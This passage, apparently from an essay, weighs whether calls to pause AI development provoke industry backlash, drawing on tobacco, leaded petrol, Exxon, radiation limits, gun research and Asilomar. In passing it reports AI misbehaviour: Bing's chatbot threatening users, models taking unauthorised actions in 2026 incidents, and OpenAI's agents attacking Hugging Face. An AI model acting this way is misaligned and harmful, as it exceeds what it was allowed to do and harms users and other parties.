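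So an industry can split when one of its large members has another product to sell and expects the same rule to bind its rivals. Frontier AI developers come closer to meeting the condition about rivals than the one about another product. The willingness of Amodei and Hassabis to slow down if others did resembles DuPont's preference for a treaty. But a developer that stopped training new models would have no substitute to sell, and models are nearly its whole business. The limit DuPont accepted in 1986 also let it keep selling its existing product, and it took a ban seriously only later. That precedent suggests a coordinated slowdown is more likely than a halt to divide AI companies.

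### Exxon's forecasts and its public statements

Scientists at the oil company Exxon were warning its executives about global warming by 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, assessed how accurate those warnings were. They collected 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, and found 16 projections of future temperature in seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of the projections, often with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside research.

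The researchers compared the rate of warming in each projection with the rate that thermometers later recorded. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) passed. Some graphs contained high, middle and low scenarios, and when the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 (83 per cent) passed. A second test corrected for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels, and 75 per cent passed by either count. Exxon's average projection was 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade, which matches the average of independent academic and government models within the margin of error.

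They also calculated a skill score, which compares a model's error with the error of simply assuming that the temperature would not change:

skill = 1 − (error of the model ÷ error of assuming no change)

A perfect forecast scores 100 per cent, and one worse than assuming no change scores below zero. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent, so their error was a little over a quarter that of the no-change forecast. The projections NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988, probably the best known of the period, scored 38 to 66 per cent.

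The company took a different position in public. Its scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would first become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote in a report that nobody understood the climate well enough to make "reasonable predictions". The report also stated that science could not confirm any significant warming from fossil fuels. In a 2005 television interview, Raymond said that natural variability, sunspots and the wobble of the Earth affected the climate, and that the science could not settle whether people were responsible. His successor, Rex Tillerson, was still stressing uncertainty about the main causes of climate change in 2013.

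Two of the three researchers disclose that they had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell shares in them. ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it misled anyone. The numbers are easy to check against measured temperatures. A better defence of the company is that its scientists published some of this research in peer-reviewed journals, where any climatologist could read it. But what the company told the public contradicted what it told specialists.

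The dates fit the second link of the prediction, in which companies play down a risk under pressure. In 1982, when managers circulated one of the better projections in a briefing marked proprietary, no government was close to limiting carbon dioxide. By 2000, the Kyoto Protocol had committed most rich countries to cuts, at least on paper. But companies played down the risk without anyone having to demand a halt to oil production.

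### Tactics shared across industries

Several research teams have asked how far such methods spread beyond these cases. White and Bero (2010), in *Corporate Manipulation of Research*, sorted the tactics in internal documents into six kinds: funding research, publishing it, suppressing it, distorting public discussion, setting scientific standards, and taking favourable findings straight to decision-makers. Legg and colleagues built a larger classification from the published literature. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, compared five well-known cases and listed every tactic they could document.

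| Study | Material | Industries or cases | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Bero | Internal company documents, mostly from lawsuits | Tobacco, pharmaceuticals, vinyl chloride, lead, silica dust | 6 kinds of tactic |
| Legg and colleagues | 68 papers, books and reports | Alcohol, chemicals, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals, tobacco | 5 broad strategies, divided into 19 and then 64 narrower ones |
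| Goldberg and Vandenberg | Books, articles, journalism and legal evidence | Tobacco, coal, sugar, the pesticide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute with allied climate sceptics | 28 tactics, 5 of them common to all cases |

Goldberg and Vandenberg found the same five tactics in all five cases: attacking the design of unwelcome studies, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated or absolute language, and influencing government. They infer that these tactics are the most effective. That does not follow, because they studied no cases in which the tactics failed, and a tactic may be common because it is cheap.

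The agreement between the three studies is also less impressive than it looks, because Legg and colleagues started from White and Bero's six categories in developing their own, and all three studies drew on the tobacco files. Still, Legg and colleagues found at least 10 of their 19 middle-level strategies in every sector, including gambling, which has little in common with lead or vinyl chloride except that regulators might restrict it.

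These studies support some parts of the prediction better than others. They describe industries playing down risk throughout. In the Legg study, seven of the eight sectors monitored or attacked scientists and scientific organisations, and the more specific tactics include trying to block funding for independent research and removing scientists from positions of power. Goldberg and Vandenberg, who define the tactic more narrowly, documented attacks on opponents in only two of their five cases. An attack also does not by itself amount to marginalisation.

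### Calls for more evidence before AI rules

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare this history with the argument that governments should wait for better evidence before regulating AI. They present three similar quotations with the subject removed and ask readers to guess which is about AI. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965, about tobacco, that "we should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models, writing that the risks might justify precaution "but current evidence suggests otherwise".

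Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also wanted government to wait to make new rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen academics took a milder position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), asking for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen, including a vice president at Meta and the co-founders of several start-ups, had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose. The academics later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying what these were.

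Casper and colleagues warn against assuming that everyone who asks for evidence speaks for industry. Their main objection to waiting for evidence is that waiting does not produce it. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers routinely advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a court might later read what they wrote. And much AI research comes from the companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded at some point.

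Casper and colleagues base their proposed remedy on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation governs how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, report incidents, commission outside risk assessments or protect whistleblowers. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label requirement is process. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, since these produce the missing information at little cost. They list 15 such measures and judged that the United States had fully adopted one of them by February 2025, a government institute for AI safety.

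A pause is a severe substantive rule under this definition, so the paper supports the 2023 letter less than its comparison with tobacco might suggest. Someone could accept the whole paper and still oppose a halt in training because there is too little evidence for one, as long as they supported registration and incident reporting in the meantime.

That proviso is a useful test of sincerity. Someone who asks for more evidence but also opposes rules that would produce it probably has another reason for wanting delay. The seventeen academics do fairly well by this standard. They called for a registry, evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that the academics gave regulators no definite role in any of it.

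### How far the comparison holds

When the cancer doctor testified in 1965, the evidence being demanded already existed. Researchers had been linking smoking to cancer for more than 25 years, and the US Surgeon General had published a report on its dangers. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophe. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". The title of their book, *AI Snake Oil*, suggests that they are not allies of the industry. Tobacco companies paid for much of the disagreement about smoking, but some experts dispute forecasts of AI catastrophe without being paid to.

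Ozone is a better parallel on this point. Molina and Rowland were forecasting harm that nobody had seen, and they were right. CFCs can stay in the air for a century, so waiting for measured damage meant accepting more of it. A warning can therefore deserve attention before anyone has documented harm. But other chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory and look for chlorine in the stratosphere, and Exxon's scientists could state their forecast in degrees per decade. People who predict that AI will escape human control have no comparable agreed quantity. They can test parts of the argument, such as whether models take unauthorised actions, and the incidents of 2026 count as evidence on those parts. Experts disagree about how much such behaviour raises the chance of a catastrophe.

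The comparison is closer for more ordinary harms, such as discrimination. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, said that there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Casper and colleagues cite several studies which found that language models trained to avoid openly biased statements still associate different groups of people with different traits. A company could measure these associations now and hide the results, much as a cigarette company hid its own.

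Frontier developers differ from the older industries most in how much they conceal. Cigarette makers said their product was safe, whereas the heads of AI companies have said publicly that theirs might be catastrophic. By 2026 some of them wanted a slower pace, though others did not. The gap Coxon alleges between executives' public and private views is much smaller than the one between the tobacco companies' files and the Frank Statement. The people Casper and colleagues quote as asking for delay are mostly investors, politicians and academics. If anyone in AI resembles the 1954 advertisers, it is more likely to be an investor such as Casado, who has money at stake and plays down the risk of catastrophe, than a developer who warns about it.

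Candour doesn't prove good faith, though. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power, and it may hope for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, a form of regulatory capture. AI companies' voluntary safety commitments may be sincere, or they may serve the same purpose as the tobacco industry's did. The 1989 planning document settled that question for tobacco, but no comparable document from an AI company has become public.

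This absence is weak evidence, because outsiders seldom see such papers without a lawsuit or a leak. The first major studies of internal tobacco files appeared in 1995, 41 years after the Frank Statement. One of them, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, relied on papers from an anonymous source, Congress and the private collection of a former company officer. Bero notes that similar insight is "not available for most corporate sectors". The same problem makes comparisons between industries unreliable. Legg and colleagues found all 19 of their middle-level strategies in tobacco and 18 in chemicals, where lawsuits had opened the archives, but only 10 in gambling and 12 in extraction, where they mostly had not. Gambling companies may use fewer of these strategies, or their files may just still be private.

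A more serious limit is that all these researchers chose industries already suspected of deceit. If regulators threatened 100 industries and 20 of them manufactured doubt, anyone who studied only those 20 would find the tactics every time and learn nothing about the other 80. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disinformation Playbook*, a campaign document with no reason to favor business, states that most companies do not engage in disinformation. In the well-known cases, the warnings also turned out to be correct. Historians pay little attention to industries that rightly asked for more evidence about a false alarm, though those industries would have said many of the same things. Goldberg and Vandenberg concede that some of the 28 tactics they list have legitimate uses, so finding a few of them in a debate about AI does not establish who is honest.

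These cases also can't show much about the effect of asking for a pause. Tobacco companies organised in response to published research and customers' fears, before anyone had seriously proposed banning cigarettes. They later used the same methods to fight limits on smoking in public places. Exxon's executives cast doubt on climate science when governments were discussing gradual cuts. Scientists asked for a ban almost at once only in the ozone case, and DuPont disputed their theory and their proposal at the same time, so its files are unlikely to show which it objected to more. These cases suggest that a threat to sales is enough to start the opposition.

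## What happened to scientists who gave warnings in other fields

Company files record how managers responded to a warning, but seldom what happened to the person who gave it. In four well-known American cases since the 1960s, researchers whose findings were unwelcome lost grants, posts or seats on expert panels. In a fifth case, scientists asked for a pause in their own research, and most of them later became more successful.

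### Clair Patterson and leaded petrol

Oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) recounts that companies paid for nearly all research on lead and health for the next 50 years. Most of the money went to Robert Kehoe, the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. Kehoe concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body because he found it in factory workers who did not handle the additive and in villagers outside Mexico City. But both groups had been exposed to lead, the workers through the factory's air and the villagers through the pottery they ate from.

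Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), discovered widespread lead pollution while measuring the age of the Earth. Lead from the air kept contaminating his samples, so he built a laboratory clean enough to keep it out. He then tested ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and Greenland ice, and found that industry had raised the amount of lead in people's bodies about a hundredfold. In 1965 he published this warning in a medical journal and called for the "elimination" of the worst sources, including leaded petrol and the solder in food cans, according to Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out*.

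Patterson later recalled that visitors from Ethyl had tried to "buy me out through research support". He answered with a lecture predicting that scientists would one day shut their business down. Afterwards the US Public Health Service did not renew a long-standing contract with him, and the American Petroleum Institute ended a large one. Some of Caltech's trustees asked his department chairman to dismiss him. When the National Research Council assembled a panel on airborne lead in the early 1970s, it left out Patterson and three other scientists with long experience of the subject, and made Kehoe a consultant. Employees of DuPont, which also made the additive, wrote parts of the panel's draft.

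But Patterson kept his job. He had already testified before Edmund Muskie's Senate subcommittee in 1966, a week after Kehoe. After about a decade of exclusion from expert panels, he sat on the Academy's second lead panel, which published his dissent as a separate chapter in 1980. As the United States removed lead from petrol, the average blood lead level in American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s.

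The evidence for the lost contracts is a letter that Patterson wrote in 1992, more than 20 years after the events, to Needleman, a fellow lead researcher who admired him. University of Chicago Magazine's *Clair C. Patterson* reports that the Petroleum Institute had been paying for his research on lead in the oceans. He had used the results against its members' product, so the institute's motive is fairly easy to guess. Nobody has produced a comparable explanation for the Public Health Service, which did not sell petrol. There is a record of who sat on the first panel, but not of why Patterson was left out.

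### John Gofman, Arthur Tamplin and radiation limits

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It also funded the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, where John Gofman, a physician and chemist, studied the health effects of radiation with his former student Arthur Tamplin. In October 1969 they said that federal limits on public exposure were far too lax.

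The limit was an average of 0.17 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year, or about 5 rem by the age of 30. Gofman and Tamplin assumed that each rem, however small the dose, raises a person's risk of cancer by 1 per cent. About 280 in every 100,000 Americans developed cancer each year, so a 5 per cent increase would add 14 cases per 100,000, or 14,000 a year among roughly 100 million adults over 30. They added 2,000 because children are more sensitive to radiation, and later doubled the total to 32,000. They acknowledged that nuclear power had not exposed the public to anything near the limit, but wanted the government to cut the limit at least tenfold.

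Many radiation experts rejected Gofman and Tamplin's assumptions. In his hostile 2023 history, *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, Edward Calabrese notes that official committees a decade later put the risk about ten times lower. But when the Surgeon General, Jesse Steinfeld, asked for a review of the radiation limits in early 1970, he enclosed a letter to Muskie that described the pair's method as "similar in principle" to that of the official expert groups.

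Tamplin also proposed a moratorium on building nuclear plants in his draft of a paper for a December 1969 conference. This was one of the passages that most worried Roger Batzel, the associate director who made him revise the paper. *Fallout over Radiation*, a chapter from a history of nuclear regulation, calls this censorship indefensible. It also shows that the commissioners had discussed restricting Tamplin and Gofman but decided to let other scientists criticise them instead. Gofman later claimed that Batzel had left little in the paper but "prepositions and conjunctions", although the version Tamplin delivered was still forceful.

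What happened next is less certain. Gofman told interviewers for the Department of Energy's *Oral Histories* that the Commission had taken away all 13 of Tamplin's staff by 1972. The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage* gives the number as 12 of the 13. Gofman recalled Batzel telling him in 1972 that the Commission wanted to end Gofman's research funding of $250,000 a year, and that otherwise it would take the same sum from the laboratory's budget and other people would lose their jobs. The head of the National Cancer Institute seemed keen to replace the money, but a deputy then wrote to refuse. Gofman closed his research programme and returned to his professorship at Berkeley. He never again had funding on that scale, and Tamplin also left Livermore.

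The Atomic Energy Commission denied that it had punished anyone. Its minutes from September 1970, *The 135th meeting of the Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine*, record that two of its officials investigated at Livermore and found no evidence of reprisal. Muskie rejected their report as biased. The report also came before the threat to Gofman's funding, so it can't settle the matter. John Totter, who ran the Commission's biology division, gave the government's historians a conflicting account, according to a note in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*. *Fallout over Radiation* concludes that the two scientists' claim of persecution had some foundation but that they greatly embellished it. Their manner had also made them enemies. In March 1970 Gofman told an audience that there was "not a shred of honesty" in any of the Commission's officials.

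Retaliation is plausible, but much of the evidence for it depends on one participant's memory. No one can say how much of the hostility was due to the proposed moratorium either, because the Commission's officials had quarrelled with Tamplin earlier in 1969 over a paper on nuclear fallout that did not call for a pause.

The two men nonetheless had a large influence on policy. In January 1970 the government ordered the review, which the National Academy of Sciences carried out. In 1971 the Commission proposed stricter limits on releases from reactors, which *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* describes as a retreat. The Commission's own regulatory staff had already wanted deeper cuts than Gofman and Tamplin did, so the pair do not deserve all the credit. Calabrese, who thinks their science was poor, still considers them about as successful as any two scientists in changing how governments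 assess cancer risk. They lost their funding and their posts while policy was moving towards their position, so the third and fourth links of the predicted backlash do not always occur together.

### US research on gun injuries after 1996

The clearest documents come from a case in which Congress cut the funding. Arthur Kellermann and colleagues found, in a 1993 study funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), that people who kept a gun at home were more likely to be killed there. The National Rifle Association, the main American gun-owners' lobby, campaigned to abolish the CDC's injury centre, which it accused of promoting gun control.

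The centre survived, but in 1996 Congress attached a condition to its budget. The Dickey Amendment, named after Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas, barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also diverted $2.6 million to research on brain injuries. *Silencing the Science on Gun Research* (2013), by Kellermann and Frederick Rivara, points out that the CDC had spent exactly that amount on firearm research the year before. Both authors had a personal stake, but the matching sums leave little doubt about the purpose.

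The CDC largely stopped funding gun research, although the amendment did not forbid it. Nobody could say in advance what would count as promoting gun control, and officials had already seen Congress take the money away once. In 2011 Congress extended similar wording to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research.

In *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence* (2017), David Stark and Nigam Shah calculated how much federal research funding and how many publications each of 30 leading causes of death in the United States would have if both followed the number of deaths. For 2004 to 2015, they predicted $1.4 billion for gun violence, which received $22 million, or 1.6 per cent of that amount. It had 4.5 per cent of the predicted publications.

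These figures compare gun violence with other causes of death, not with gun research before 1996, so they do not isolate the effect of the amendment. Falls were even more poorly funded than gun violence, although no lobby opposes research on them. Medical research funding tends to go to diseases, and injuries of every kind get less than their death tolls would suggest. The amendment probably explains why the CDC abandoned the subject, but only part of the gap between $22 million and $1.4 billion.

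Replacement funding came slowly. California began funding a research centre at its state university in 2016, and a private foundation committed $20 million in 2018. In December 2019 Congress gave the CDC and NIH $25 million between them, the first federal money earmarked for the subject in more than 20 years. The amendment stayed in force, although Dickey had by then changed his mind and publicly argued for the research.

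The gun researchers had measured a harm, and their opponents accused them of campaigning. Congress then passed a rule against advocacy that in practice stopped research. Leicht fears a similar outcome for AI safety, although in the gun case it happened without a separate protest movement.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Stanford University opened the Internet Observatory in 2019 to study how people abuse online platforms. In 2020 the Observatory and the University of Washington led a partnership that tracked false claims about the US election and reported some of them to social media companies. A similar project on Covid vaccines followed. Critics, mostly Republicans, said the researchers had helped the government censor lawful speech. The researchers replied that the companies had made their own decisions.

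After Republicans won the House of Representatives, a committee under Jim Jordan demanded the Observatory's records and subpoenaed Stanford in 2023. Private plaintiffs sued the university and individual researchers. Alex Stamos, the Observatory's founding director, stepped down that November. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the Observatory and had not renewed the contract of its research manager, Renée DiResta. The Observatory's election research ended, and Platformer reported that the legal cases had cost the university millions of dollars.

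Stanford denied that it was dismantling anything. It said its child safety work would continue and that the Observatory's founding grants would soon run out. It also complained that lawsuits and congressional investigations were discouraging research. Both explanations may be true, because a donor has less reason to renew a grant when some of the institution's money and attention goes to lawyers. No public document shows how Stanford weighed the two. A few weeks later the Supreme Court threw out a related case against the federal government because the plaintiffs had not shown they had the right to sue, but the election team did not return.

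The University of Washington faced many of the same demands, but its centre went on to study rumours about the 2024 election. The centre's director, Kate Starbird, was a professor at the university, whereas neither Stamos nor DiResta had a tenured post at Stanford. Two universities are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that pressure does the most damage where an institution can end a project by letting contracts expire.

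### What a review of intimidation found

Individual stories can't show how common such treatment is. The broadest attempt to collect cases is *Intimidation against advocates and researchers* (Evans-Reeves, Matthes and colleagues, 2024), which covers people who study or campaign against tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food. It reviews 64 sources that drew on original data or documents and reported at least one instance of intimidation. The team searched six academic databases for work published between January 2000 and February 2022, followed up references, searched news and the web, and checked the websites of 29 organisations.

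| Type of intimidation | Sources reporting it (of 64) |
|---|---|
| Public attacks on reputation | 32 |
| Legal threats or action | 14 |
| Surveillance | 10 |
| Complaints to authorities | 9 |
| Freedom of information requests | 8 |
| Complaints to the person or their organisation | 6 |
| Physical threats or violence | 6 |
| Bribery | 3 |
| Cyberattacks | 2 |
| Burglary | 1 |

Opponents called researchers "extremists", "prohibitionists" and "food fascists", or accused them of wasting public money. Of the 32 sources on such attacks, 23 identified the attackers as third parties with links to an industry, such as front groups and paid consultants. Nobody established who was responsible for the violence, the cyberattacks or the burglary. In the worst case, gunmen in Nigeria killed two people at the home of a tobacco campaigner in 2012.

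Some of the consequences would count as marginalisation. American campaigners resigned, or stopped pushing for smoke-free laws and ran programmes to help smokers quit, which were less of a threat to tobacco sales. Academics took their names off papers for fear of lawsuits. Other attacks failed, and campaigners defeated some attempts to cut off their funding. Many of those who fought back or carried on as before saw the rules they wanted pass, often after long delays. The review can't show whether their responses contributed to this.

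On the question of radical flanks, the review also cites Philip Morris's plans to weaken the finances and credibility of tobacco control groups while building relationships with the "moderate" ones. A company that does this is trying to split the movement. The moderates may gain access as a result, but whether they also gain influence depends on what the company wants from them.

The counts are of publications, so one much-discussed incident can appear several times, and an attack that a researcher told nobody about does not appear at all. The search was for attacks, so it can't show what share of researchers are attacked. Tobacco accounts for 40 of the 64 sources and alcohol for only six, perhaps again because the tobacco archives are open. Twenty-four of the sources do not discuss how the intimidation affected its targets.

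Nearly two-thirds of the review's sources are journal articles. But most such incidents are documented outside academic journals, according to *They try to suppress us, but we should be louder*, a 2023 interview study of tobacco control whose team included Matthes. The review searched news and websites mainly for types of intimidation not found in the journals, so it very likely undercounts incidents, even if it covers most types.

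### Biologists who asked for a pause and prospered

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues, including several of the field's leading scientists, published a letter in *Science*. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to bacterial DNA. They urged caution about joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also wanted NIH to write safety guidelines and help bring scientists together to discuss the risks.

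As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger of each experiment, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed restrictions. In June 1976 NIH issued its guidelines, making the precautions a condition of its grants.

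The call provoked a different reaction from the one Bostrom describes. Politicians concluded that if the scientists themselves were frightened, someone else should be in charge. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months. In 1977 members of Congress introduced a series of bills to regulate the field, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a national commission. Biologists, including some who had made the original call, lobbied against the bills and presented new evidence that the standard laboratory bacteria were unlikely to survive in people. Kennedy withdrew his support for his bill that autumn. A House version failed in 1978, and NIH began to relax its guidelines soon after.

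The organisers' careers did not suffer. David Baltimore won a Nobel Prize in 1975 and Berg in 1980, though the prizes were for their research and are not evidence that the call helped. Herbert Boyer, another signatory, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Maxine Singer, who helped raise the alarm in 1973 and organise Asilomar, later became president of the Carnegie Institution. Robert Sinsheimer, a Caltech biologist who thought the guidelines too weak, became chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 1977.

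This case differed from the others in several ways. The scientists who called for the pause and their colleagues did the experiments themselves, so they could start it without persuading a company or a legislature. The general pause lasted only about seven months, and most of the restricted work had a clear way to resume. Hardly anyone was selling products made with the technique, since Genentech did not yet exist when the scientists met at Asilomar. Patterson, by contrast, wanted oil companies to give up a product they had sold for 40 years.

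The 2023 letter on AI called for a pause of similar length, but most of the people who wrote it did not control the training runs they wanted to stop. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement are closer to Berg's position because they do the work, but they can't stop it by agreeing among themselves unless so many leave that their employers can't replace them.

### Conditions that recur

Dependence on a single funder is the most obvious common factor in the losses. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for Gofman's and Tamplin's research, their laboratory and most of their colleagues. The CDC had been the main funder of gun research. But NIH was just as dominant in molecular biology, and it protected the scientists who had called for a pause by accepting their proposal and making everyone it funded comply. A dominant funder's decisions are hard to escape, whether it chooses to punish scientists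 or support them.

Some legislators helped scientists who gave warnings, and others attacked them. Congress cut funding for gun research, and a House committee investigated the Stanford researchers. In the earlier cases, Senator Muskie gave Patterson and Gofman a national audience, and his questions led to the review of radiation limits. Meanwhile Chet Holifield, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, threatened Gofman, who remembered him saying of earlier critics, "We got them, and we'll get you." Scientists were most at risk when hostile politicians also controlled their funding.

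The evidence is best for institutional protection, because some of the comparisons are within a single dispute. In each case, those with more secure academic posts lost less. Patterson lost contracts but kept his post at Caltech. Gofman had a professorship to return to, although it did not replace his research budget. Tamplin, who had no professorship, lost his staff first. The centre at the University of Washington outlasted Stanford's election team.

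Like the industries whose files historians have studied, these cases are famous because something dramatic happened in them, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a loss is. They do suggest that moving a small amount of money may be enough to cause one. After Congress moved $2.6 million in 1996, the CDC avoided gun violence research for two decades.

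## What AI companies, investors and officials said after each call

The heads of the largest frontier developers warned of catastrophe soon after the 2023 letter and again in September 2026, while a chipmaker, several investors and some smaller competitors questioned their motives. Bostrom expects AI firms and officials to "close ranks to downplay risk" once people push for a pause, but the firms have been divided. American officials did play down the risk, as he expects, but they had started before the calls of late 2025 and 2026.

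### Cautious developers and open critics in 2023

None of the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed the first pause letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that April that he agreed about the need for caution, but that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. On 30 May Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a pause, which may be why they could sign it. Still, it emphasised the risk rather than playing it down, and it came only ten weeks after the letter.

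Elon Musk signed the pause letter but launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Open opposition came mostly from people outside those three companies. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, argued that only governments could enforce a moratorium and that having them halt a technology they did not understand would be terrible policy. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund, published a report in May that compared fears about AI with earlier panics over new technologies and advised lawmakers not to rush into regulation.

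Some of the letter's harshest critics wanted tighter control of AI companies. The linguist Emily Bender and three colleagues, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of language models the letter had cited, complained that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and passed over what companies were already doing, such as taking people's data and exploiting workers. They asked for rules on transparency. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York, argued that spring that the main problem was the concentration of power in a few technology companies. These critics may have weakened the signatories' credibility somewhat, since journalists could report that experts disagreed. But the critics had no profits to protect, and counting them with the industry would exaggerate the backlash.

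### Officials turn against safety in 2025

In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He said that when a large company requests safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company. The speech came nearly two years after the first pause letter and three weeks after Donald Trump took office, so the change of government explains it better than the letter.

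In May 2023, Altman asked a Senate committee for an agency to license the most powerful models. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. This change fits the second link better than any other developer's. But by then the administration opposed such rules and Chinese competitors were strong, and either could have changed his mind.

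That October David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of the systems he was helping to build but did not ask for a pause. In the same week Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also questioned the motives of safety groups. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, summarised the two men as alleging that some advocates served themselves or hidden billionaires. The groups saw the allegation as an attempt to intimidate them.

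Both attacks came several days before the Future of Life Institute published its statement on superintelligence, so the statement can't have provoked them. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign it. That is hard to interpret, since leaders of companies building superintelligence might decline to sign a call for a ban whether or not they had become less worried.

### A public split in September 2026

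People reacted to Amodei's 12 September essay within hours. Most of the positions in the table come from Huang and Isaac's *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. The last column adds what each speaker's business stood to gain or lose.

| Speaker | Position | Stated reason | Business interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | A slower, coordinated pace with outside evaluators | Researchers can't keep building safely at the present speed | Sells frontier models, and would keep its place if rivals slowed too |
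| Altman (OpenAI), Musk (SpaceX), Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Agreed on a slower pace, but seemed to differ on the means | Concern about safety | Much the same as Anthropic's |
| Satya Nadella (Microsoft) | Backed independent auditors, and wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster | A handful of organisations should not control AI | Sells cloud computing and AI products to other businesses |
| Jensen Huang (Nvidia) | Developers were stressing security problems to create demand | They were about to sell security products | Sells the chips that developers train on |
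| Aidan Gomez (Cohere) | Opposed letting the leaders coordinate, which he called a cartel | A few dominant companies would set rules for everyone | Runs a smaller developer that competes with them |
| Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | A few laboratories can't solve safety behind closed doors | The work needs to be open | Hosts openly shared models, and had agreed to sell the company to Nvidia |
| Bill Gurley (venture capitalist) | Companies must not write the rules or know the regulators | Conflicts of interest | Invests in technology companies |
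| David Sacks (investor and Trump adviser) | Developers could slow down without government help | Their motives were not purely altruistic | Invests in technology companies |

Most of the objectors would have lost money or bargaining power. Slower training means fewer orders for Nvidia, and a smaller developer has little reason to welcome rules that its larger rivals helped design. Delangue is a less obvious case, because OpenAI's agents had attacked his company that summer. He accepted that safety was a problem but objected to who would be in charge of it.

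Nadella does not fit either camp. On 14 September, Microsoft published what it called a humanist code of conduct, which states that AI models should remain subordinate to humanity, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) also lists him with Jensen Huang among the executives trying to give the public a more hopeful message about AI. The two efforts are compatible because a company can want both auditors and customers.

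Business interest is weak evidence of why the leading developers wanted to slow down, because it would also have explained a refusal. A joint slowdown would stop anyone from overtaking them, but they earn their money from new models. Jensen Huang made his remark at a conference the week before Amodei's essay appeared, which weakens it as evidence of a backlash against Amodei's call.

Sacks objected that a company that does not want to build superintelligence can agree not to build it. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, agreed that developers were free to slow down but said their competitors certainly would not. Developers want coordination for the same reason. A company that stops alone loses ground and may not make the world any safer, so Amodei wanted regulators to let the companies coordinate safety standards. Gomez's complaint is harder to answer, because competition law exists to stop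 dominant firms from agreeing to produce less, and a slowdown would involve a very similar agreement.

### The "hoax" posts

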